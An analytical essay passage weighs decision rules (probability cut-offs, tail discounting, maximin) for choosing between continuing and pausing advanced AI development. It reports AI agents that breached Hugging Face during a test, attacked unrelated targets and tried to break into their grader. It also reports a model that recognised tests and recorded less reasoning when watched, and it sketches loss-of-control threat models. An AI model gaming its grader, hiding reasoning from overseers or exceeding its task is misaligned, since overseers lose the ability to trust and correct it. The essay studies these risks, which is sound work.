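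The dilemma shows that both extremes fail, so a workable standard has to lie between them. Courts manage with standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt", although nobody can say exactly where reasonable doubt begins. Some defenders of precaution use a sliding scale, on which a worse catastrophe needs less evidence, but never less than a fixed minimum. Preliminary evidence could then justify precautions against extinction but not against a minor pollutant. A conspiracy theory about mobile phone networks would fall below the minimum however terrible the illness it predicted. The most exact way to state that minimum is as a probability cut-off.

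### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Treating extinction as a finite loss, as Rendall proposes, does not remove the need for a minimum probability, because a finite loss can still be enormous. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions. Smith doesn't believe him. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, refusing would cause several deaths in expectation, which is worse than losing a wallet. Assigning the threat a lower probability doesn't solve the problem, because the stranger can always describe a worse disaster. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging.

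In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith (not Martin Smith) defends the milder view that a rational person may do this but doesn't have to. In the simplest version, which Kosonen explains in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the chooser assumes that very unlikely outcomes won't happen and maximises expected value over the rest. Martin Smith would therefore ignore the stranger's threat and keep his wallet.

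In the eighteenth century, Buffon and Condorcet each proposed a probability below which a risk could be ignored. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which he thought most people ignored. Condorcet used similar reasoning to reach 1 in 144,768. Even probabilities this small matter much more when everyone is at risk at once. With eight billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths. Rendall thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to take account of the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if it was only about three in a million, which is below both cut-offs.

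The estimates of extinction from AI that Bengio, Hinton and others give are far above either cut-off, so ignoring tiny probabilities would not end the debate over a pause. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen also rejects the general argument that existential risks are too improbable to count, and the related argument that people can ignore the risk because their own chance of making the difference is so small. Cut-offs matter more for more far-fetched claims, such as the claim that a pause might prevent the invention of a cure for some future plague that kills everyone.

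### A paradox about tiny chances

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a puzzle that any rule for tiny probabilities must address. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

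Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough prize. On a *timid* theory, it is sometimes wrong to accept a slightly lower probability of winning, however much the prize grows. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must give up transitivity, so that each gamble in a series can be better than the one before even though the last is not better than the first.

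A probability cut-off makes a theory timid. In this example, someone who applies a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 but otherwise maximises expected years of life accepts the first 9,205 swaps. They refuse the 9,206th because it would take their chance of surviving the night just below the cut-off, even though the offer is no worse than the earlier ones. The cut-off also comes too late to do much good, because by then their chance of surviving the night is already only about 1 in 10,000.

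The same puzzle arises for bad outcomes, where Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, even harder to defend. Suppose one option carries a 1-in-10,001 chance of human extinction, and another, otherwise identical, carries a 1-in-9,999 chance that one person dies. Someone who ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000 would disregard the extinction but count the single death, and so would choose to risk extinction. Few people who want to avoid catastrophe would accept that. But the alternative is to let arbitrarily small chances dominate a decision if the stakes are high enough, which is the same reasoning that led to the stranger being given the wallet. Kosonen regards the debate as unresolved.

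### One risk or twenty

Another defect of a cut-off is that the result can depend on how an analyst divides up a risk, which could affect real decisions about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction. If the analyst reports this as a single risk, it is above the cut-off. If the analyst divides it into more than ten equally likely routes, no two of which can happen together, each route is below the cut-off, even though the total risk is the same.

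| Description of the risk | Chance of each item | Above the cut-off? | Total risk that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five routes | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Twenty routes | 1 in 20,000 | No | None |

The twenty routes add up to the same 1 in 1,000, or eight million deaths in expectation, but the rule no longer counts the danger once the report lists the routes separately. If the remedy has a single 1-in-5,000 route to extinction, the rule treats the activity as safe and the remedy as dangerous, although the activity is five times as likely to kill everyone. Expected value does not have this problem, because the expected deaths from the twenty routes add up to the expected deaths from the activity as a whole.

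The same thing can happen over time. If a company releases twenty AI systems, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing extinction, it could ignore the risk every time even though the total risk is about 1 in 1,000.

Martin Smith finds that always describing outcomes in the finest possible detail does not fix the problem. Drilling into a wall might release some exact quantity of plaster, wood or concrete, and a sufficiently precise list contains millions of outcomes, each with a probability below the cut-off. Ignoring them all leaves nothing to calculate with. Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but every possible result is too improbable to count.

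Defenders can reply that the cut-off should apply to the combined chance of everything at least as bad. Beckstead and Thomas build this into a rule they call *tail discounting*, in which the chooser ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to the cut-off. In the example, the chance of extinction or worse is 1 in 1,000 however many routes the analyst lists, so it counts. Even if some routes are slightly worse than others, the rule can ignore at most 1 in 10,000 of probability at the bad end, which is a tenth of the danger. The ranking also answers the question of which outcomes to ignore, which Pruss raises about ignoring improbable outcomes only up to a fixed total.

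Tail discounting solves the partition problem, but it is still timid. Simple discounting treats two policies as equally good if the only difference is that one carries a 1-in-20,000 chance of extinction. This violates dominance, the principle that an option that is sometimes better and never worse should be preferred. Tail discounting uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, so it picks the safer policy, but it switches to the dangerous one if that saves a single dollar. It therefore gives little weight to even cheap safety measures against risks below the threshold. Another approach is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, versions of this approach either produce circular preferences or violate dominance in other ways.

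Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring small risks. People may know probabilities only with limited precision, and perhaps nothing they know could distinguish one in a trillion from zero. This supports rounding down a wild claim like the stranger's. It gives much less support to a fixed cut-off such as 1 in 10,000, since engineers and doctors have good evidence about many risks smaller than that. Anyone who rounds down should first add up the probabilities of the different routes to catastrophe, because many routes that each fall below the cut-off can together make a large risk.

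Martin Smith proposes that whether people may ignore a risk should depend on how abnormal the bad outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. He calls this *normic* risk. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite the slight chance of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by picking one of a million revolvers, only one of them loaded, and firing it at an innocent person, even if that were less likely to kill. Smith's explanation is that something would have to go badly wrong for a short drive to kill someone, whereas picking the loaded revolver is as normal as picking any other. Normic risk is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about what would be normal. Soares thinks extinction is what would ordinarily happen if anyone built superhuman AI with current methods, while more optimistic people think it would take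 an unusual series of failures.

### When the standard applies to one side only

Critics have long said that the precautionary principle applies a double standard. *Precautionary Principle (version 2)* (Munthe 2020) describes one such charge, that the principle is consistent only because it exempts the status quo from scrutiny, even though the status quo may be very dangerous. Munthe answers that people can apply the principle to the status quo as they would to any other option. They don't always do so. Read thinks society should avoid new forms of potential pollution without requiring any evidence that they are harmful. Unless he is equally lenient toward the claim that avoiding them would do harm, he requires less evidence for one danger than for the other. Elsewhere he does ask people to consider the dangers of caution, such as the harm of never leaving the house for fear of traffic.

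The bias in Read's rule can also run the other way. Phillips-Robins warns American agencies against demanding "implausibly definite justifications" for policies that reduce catastrophic risk, since their benefits are always highly uncertain. An agency shows this opposite bias if it waits for proof before restricting a technology but accepts a rough guess about what the restriction would cost.

In the debate over a pause, the clearest sign of a double standard is asking only one side to explain how its predicted catastrophe would happen. A critic of the pause might demand a step-by-step account of how an AI system would kill everyone, then assert that a pause would end in dictatorship without saying who would seize power or how. A supporter might accept that a system smarter than people would escape their control, yet dismiss the danger of dictatorship because nobody has described it in detail.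 People can also treat uncertainty unevenly. Read argues that if climate models are unreliable, warming could turn out much worse than they predict, which is a reason for more caution. By the same reasoning, a long pause could turn out much worse than people expect, because forecasts about it are unreliable too.

The invented numbers in Table A show how much this can matter. The combined chance of extinction or lasting collapse is 12% under Continue and 15% under Pause. If a supporter of the pause dismisses its 12% chance of collapse as a mere story and rescales the other outcomes to add up to 100%, the risk under Pause falls to about 3.4%. If an opponent instead dismisses the 8% chance of extinction under Continue and rescales in the same way, the risk under Continue falls to about 4.3%. Each has made their preferred option look several times safer than the other without learning anything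 new. Dismissing both figures would leave the risks close, at about 4.3% under Continue and 3.4% under Pause.

One way to check for bias is to ask whether an argument considered strong enough to count against continuing would also be accepted against pausing if the evidence were of the same quality. This check won't catch every bias, because a standard can be the same for both sides and still favour one. Treaties, arms races and dictatorships have long histories, but nobody has built a superhuman AI system. Requiring a historical precedent for every catastrophe would therefore exclude most of the dangers of continuing while admitting many of the dangers of pausing. A fairer standard would accept either a precedent or a well-supported explanation of how the catastrophe could happen.

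## What could go catastrophically wrong if development continues and if it pauses

Applying the same standard of evidence to continued development and to a pause means listing the dangers of both and asking how each danger would happen and what evidence supports it. It also means specifying the kind of pause, because a six-week delay at one company and a worldwide halt lasting decades have almost no dangers in common.

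### Which pause

The risks of a pause depend partly on who stops. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates restraint that one company or country can practise alone from restraint that several must practise together. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. A company that drops out of the race can't start a war or create a world police force by doing so, but its rivals carry on. A worldwide halt stops the rivals too, but someone has to enforce it, which could lead to either of those outcomes.

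Another difference is what ends the halt. It can last for a fixed period, until some condition holds, or indefinitely. Short fixed delays seem to achieve little. Anthropic's six-week delay affects only pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, while other research goes on. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) he adds that the true delay is probably slightly longer. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development now and then negotiate with China. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a freeze that both countries negotiate, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty with no fixed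 end, and answers objections to it in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*

| Proposal | Who stops | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | One company, pretraining only | At least six weeks pass |
| Lifland's first step | The United States | A deal with China, or signs that China will race regardless |
| Rice's freeze | The United States and China | Both can ensure that leading AI cannot overtake human control |
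| PauseAI's treaty | Every country | Broad agreement that developers know how to build advanced AI safely |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Every country | Superintelligence can go ahead safely, perhaps after decades |

Whether a halt leaves room for safety research depends on its design. A ban on all large training runs would stop researchers from studying the kind of system they hope to make safe, so PauseAI would let regulators approve some runs. Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints, each with a standard that developers can meet. He admits that this is hard to arrange between rivals. Inspectors judging an American system would need to see how it worked, and the US government would assume that its secrets would reach China. A complete halt is simpler, but it leaves the least room for the research it is meant to allow time for.

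### Catastrophes and ordinary costs

Catastrophe here means human extinction or the lasting collapse of civilisation, including a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Much of what people fear from a pause is less severe than that. The largest such harm is delayed medicine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if he is right, even a short delay could lead to a great many deaths. A decision rule may give those deaths enormous weight even though civilisation would survive them.

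Some smaller AI companies told NPR that a freeze would hobble their businesses and lock in the lead of the largest developers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals shut out in this way might have to close or sell themselves to the leaders. That would be bad for competition, but world dictatorship would be far worse, and critics of a pause sometimes use "concentrated power" for both.

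The same distinction should also apply to the dangers of continuing development. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be one of the costliest accidents in history, but people would recover from it.

### Dangers of continuing

Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control. An AI system gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how it will act in a new situation. A system with goals its developers did not intend might resist correction, and a capable enough one might succeed. The danger grows if AI systems design their own successors, because people then have less time to notice a fault and fix it.

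There is now direct evidence for the early steps of this route. In summer 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the L.A. Times. OpenAI had only meant to test them. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. Testing is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, 80,000 Hours reports, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Hubinger, of Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could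 kill all humans'*.

None of this shows an AI system that people could not stop. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. For AI to cause extinction, capabilities must keep growing faster than developers learn to control them. In his second essay, Amodei argues that whether this happens depends on choices, and that the risks can become "very small" with the right ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it.

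Misuse is a second route to catastrophe. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Noah Smith writes that there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. A depressed individual, a doomsday cult or an AI agent might release them. AI has already designed viruses that do not occur in nature, and there have always been a few people who would like to end the world. It is much less certain whether a designed virus could spread widely enough to kill most people, or how much AI would help defenders.

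A race for superintelligence might also lead to war before anyone won it. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports a warning from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two other AI executives that an all-out American effort could provoke a pre-emptive strike, for example by China. They hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter every country from making such an effort. Experts at RAND, an American research institute, were sceptical, because AI projects can be spread across several sites and rivals would struggle to tell how advanced they were. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that believed this and expected to lose would have a motive to attack, though no country has yet gone to war over AI.

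### What the estimates measure

In 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises an older survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which predates this year's incidents.

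| Who | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans within a decade | About 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term | "Meaningful" |
| Noah Smith | AI-designed viruses kill most people within a decade or two | "Substantial" |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or something similarly bad | Median 5–10%, mean 15–20% |

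The agreement around 10% is weaker evidence than it looks. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, and people who talk to one another may settle on the same round number. The estimates also aren't for a particular policy. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down might give 10% overall and a much higher figure for continuing at full speed, so Hubinger's estimate can't simply replace the invented 8% chance of extinction under Continue in Table A. We also can't tell from these figures how much a pause would help, which depends on what people would do with the time.

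### A less careful rival takes the lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A new leader might be less careful and lose control of its system, or keep control and use the system to make its own rule permanent. A voluntary pause could also let less careful companies take the lead within one country, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. Even PauseAI expects a national pause to turn out badly if another country then builds the first human-level AI. Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

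How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on what the lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times China's computing power for AI, so it could match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that a research lead is of little use while Chinese spies could steal it. This is a good argument for slowing down but a weaker one for a full stop, during which no chips would be used for research on better systems.

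A joint halt avoids the problem if both sides keep to it, and they might have reason to. In an example with made-up numbers, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. If the rival is racing, your country should race too. But if the rival has stopped, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then prefers to stop as long as the other does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

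That only works if both governments believe the danger is real. In September 2026 Trump called the fears overblown, and Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a halt.

Secret projects are harder to rule out. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the level at which the leader stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, which puts the first figure between about 1.4 and 3.9 years. Progress would probably slow during a halt,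 since researchers need chips for their experiments, though AI systems doing research might speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident in a halt lasting at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about one lasting decades.

### Enforcement leads to war or to concentrated power

Enforcing a pause requires inspectors and may require force. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site, and some research on algorithms would become illegal. PauseAI expects economic sanctions to be enough for most violators but says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. According to International Business Times, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries breaking such limits should face air strikes on their data centres.

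An air strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that the agreement was meant to prevent. States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes with bombs and computer viruses without setting off a world war, but the countries they attacked did not yet have nuclear weapons.

A pause could also give its enforcers dangerous power. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj objects that supporters of a slowdown often treat delay as its only downside, even though whoever controlled the world's computing power would hold great power themselves. Carlsmith shares this worry, and thinks the problem gets much worse if the enforcers search for algorithms as well as chips. Chips need factories and power stations, but people can work on algorithms almost anywhere, so finding every secret project would take frightening levels of surveillance.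 With less surveillance, some secret projects could continue. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such programmes.

Designers of a pause agreement could split its powers between independent bodies and make those powers expire unless members renewed them. Carlsmith also points out that aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, so a regulator could have the power to stop AI without owning it. That separation is harder to maintain internationally, where there is no neutral party. Continuing development could also concentrate power, in a company or government that got far ahead. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether pausing or continuing would concentrate power more, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

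### Computing power accumulates and capability jumps

Chips could keep improving during a pause on AI training. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI might leap from a level people understood to one they did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate, explains why this could be worse than steady progress, in which people find the faults of each system while it is still fairly weak.

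The size of the jump depends mostly on the length of the halt. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. In a passage that PauseAI quotes, the researcher Nora Belrose calculates that if that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Over six months, however, the gain would be only about 15%. The objection is therefore weak against short pauses but strong against long ones that don't restrict chipmakers.

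PauseAI replies that the halt should also cover chip development and should not be lifted until people know how to build AI safely. That second condition only helps if the halt ends as planned. If the agreement collapsed because a member withdrew, companies would rush to use whatever chips they had, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem.

### Other dangers persist without AI's help

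Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would still exist during a halt, and safe superintelligence might have protected people from them. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 6% a century. At that rate, a ten-year halt would carry a risk of about 1%, and a thirty-year halt about 3%.

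These figures are also judgements, but they help in interpreting Table A. The table gives Pause a 12% chance of lasting collapse, and background dangers of 0.1% a year would take more than 120 years to produce that. The table's numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts similar ones must expect most of the danger of a pause to come from war, tyranny or a botched restart.

The yearly risk could also change. Today's AI tools might improve defences against pandemics, or help someone start one. Superintelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the danger immediately, since Carlsmith thinks the first years after it arrives might also be dangerous. Bostrom's timing model addresses questions such as how long a halt can last before background risk outweighs the gain in safety.

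### A temporary halt becomes permanent

A pause could outlast the emergency that prompted it. Companies would lose their investors, researchers would move to other fields, and officials whose jobs depended on the ban would have little reason to end it. PauseAI takes seriously Bostrom's worry that AI could become taboo, and proposes to state in advance the conditions for resuming development. But one of those conditions is that developers can build "provably safe" AI, and quite possibly nobody will ever prove that an AI is safe.

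A permanent halt counts as a catastrophe only for people who include the loss of a possible, far better future. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds. But they deny that the choice is now or never, since people who take the time to do the job properly can still have the benefits later. Carlsmith also thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that anyone could enforce a permanent ban. A critic can't easily predict both that a ban will collapse within a few years and that it will last forever.

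No single pause has all five dangers at full strength. Stricter enforcement makes it harder for a rival to gain by cheating, but it increases the danger of war and tyranny. Little computing power builds up during a short halt, and a permanent halt never ends in a sudden restart. Adding together the worst version of each danger would therefore overstate the risk of any realistic pause. The risks of continuing offset each other less, since a race can make lost control, misuse and war more likely together.

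### Positions in late 2026

Almost everyone in the debate accepts some of the risks on both lists. In his September essay, Amodei says he wants to slow down without halting. He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt to include authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In November he proposed legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He still opposes a pause, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

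In his reply of 1 December, Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He expects safety to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he wants a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. The two men disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If it takes one or two extra years to solve, the United States might be able to slow down alone for that long, but if it takes ten, only an international agreement can provide enough time.

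thezvi notices that Amodei's first reason against a pause, that authoritarian states must not get there first, seems to apply only if China keeps going. He would like Amodei to say whether a pause that bound everyone would be desirable. The writer Scott Alexander would support one, but he opposes asking careful companies and countries to stop alone, according to thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. If the global pause never comes, Alexander argues, humanity will depend on having careful people at the leading companies. thezvi disagrees, on the ground that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

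Carlsmith favours building the ability to stop, and thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile if the world could coordinate well. He warns supporters against assuming that a pause is worth it even when the risk from AI is 1% or less. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also called for preparation. In a letter that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

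Scher and colleagues want the halt itself, and are unusually open about its drawbacks. They also accept that their agreement would give up America's lead, might leak secrets through inspections and would hurt financial markets. Trump thinks stopping is the greater danger, and says that only China is happy about the fears of AI going rogue, NPR reports. wolajacy reaches a similar conclusion out of fear that development would never restart. More than half of the AI researchers who answered a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

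### How good the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the first steps of each route to catastrophe. AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked outsiders, and a company has released a model that its testers could not vouch for. It is about as clear that a country pausing alone would soon lose its research lead, that governments sometimes cheat on arms treaties, and that nuclear and biological dangers would remain despite a pause.

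The middle steps on the paths from continuing or pausing to catastrophe are plausible but untested. Nobody knows whether the methods that fail to contain today's agents will fail in the same way with much stronger ones, or whether the United States and China could maintain a joint halt for even three years. Chips will probably keep improving if an agreement doesn't cover them, but we can only guess whether a sudden jump in capability would be uncontrollable.

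The final steps towards catastrophe are conjecture whether development continues or pauses, since no machine has ever taken control from humanity and no enforcement agency has ever become a world government. No past treaty has included anything as intrusive as worldwide monitoring of computing. Several experts have estimated the chance of extinction from AI, but Carlsmith, who examines the dangers of restraint in most detail, gives a yearly figure for background risks and none for war or tyranny caused by enforcement. Comparing the two sets of risks therefore requires either estimating the missing probabilities or using a decision rule that doesn't need them.

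## Ranking options by their worst cases

Maximin is the best-known decision rule that needs no probabilities. Someone using it finds the worst outcome each option could have, then picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1950. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write it as a formula. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* in state *s*, the chooser solves

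max over *c* of [ min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*) ].

The rule requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, so nobody has to decide whether extinction is ten times or a million times worse than a lasting dictatorship.

Maximin can be overcautious because it ignores how much better or worse one outcome is than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 in one state and 6 in the other with an option worth 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar complaint in his 1975 paper *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and a very interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Maximin favours the bad job because the flight to Chicago might crash. However, this holds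 only if nothing in New York could kill the jobseeker. If the outcomes include a fatal traffic accident on the way to the tedious job, the two worst cases are equally bad and maximin favours neither job.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls, who did most to make maximin famous, thought it suited only some decisions. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that maximin made sense for them because they had no reliable probabilities, cared very little for gains above the minimum it guaranteed, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the options it rejected. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separates this rule for uncertain choices from the maximin criterion of fairness, which judges a society by how well its worst-off members do. He gives reasons for the fairness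 criterion that don't depend on the rule, so someone can accept either without the other.

Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts with a choice between option A, under which you will either receive $100 or be shot, and option B, under which you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is clearly the sensible choice, because its worst outcome is much less bad. Gardiner's principle requires precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold and the threats are realistic. He thinks it explains why people buy insurance, and that it fits climate change because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, warming might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable.

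Critics have attacked both the principle and its application to climate. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care "very little" about what they would give up to avoid the worst case for the climate, since drastic emissions cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Aldred with another reading of the condition, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, which would let the principle apply even when the gains are large.

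A pause on AI fits Gardiner's principle badly. We do lack reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable. But the principle also requires that people care little about the gains they might give up, and most people would care about them if Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases. Aldred's reading removes that difficulty, but the principle still assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, as B does with the slap on the wrist. A pause doesn't guarantee one, because it might end in nuclear war or permanent dictatorship.

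### Maximin applied to AI

Some legal scholars still think the rule suits AI. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin. Critics had argued that governments should ignore the risk of extinction because nobody can measure it. Tokson replies that policymakers have long acted on dangers they could only guess at, such as pandemics, and that most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor later vetoed it.

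Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life. They compare AI regulators to the small island states in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, whose representative said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This duty might support safety tests, a slowdown or a pause, so it doesn't settle which to adopt.

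Tokson's argument is reasonable, but it isn't really an argument from maximin. He says that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Safety tests might reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, which would be an enormous benefit, but extinction would still be possible, so the worst case would be just as bad. The reduction therefore counts for nothing under maximin, which would favour regulation only if it made extinction impossible. Tokson's appeal to the experts' 10% has a similar problem, because maximin ignores probabilities. He needs a rule that favours lower probabilities of catastrophe.

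### Sunstein's defence of the rule

Sunstein's paralysis objection is one of the best-known attacks on strong precaution, but he has more recently defended maximin for some decisions under Knightian uncertainty. He considers four objections to maximin, starting with the one he finds weakest.

One objection is that the rule is trivial, since nobody needs decision theory to know that people should pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that there is little to argue about when precautions cost almost nothing. But most real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The harder question is whether to use maximin when the losses are that large, which would mean dropping Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for the gains.

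Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that trials have found safe and that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem, which could harm millions. Maximin requires a regulator to reject the drug. Sunstein replies that examples like this supply a probability, but the rule is meant for cases without one. He accepts that the objection has some force when people know that the probability is small but not exactly how small.

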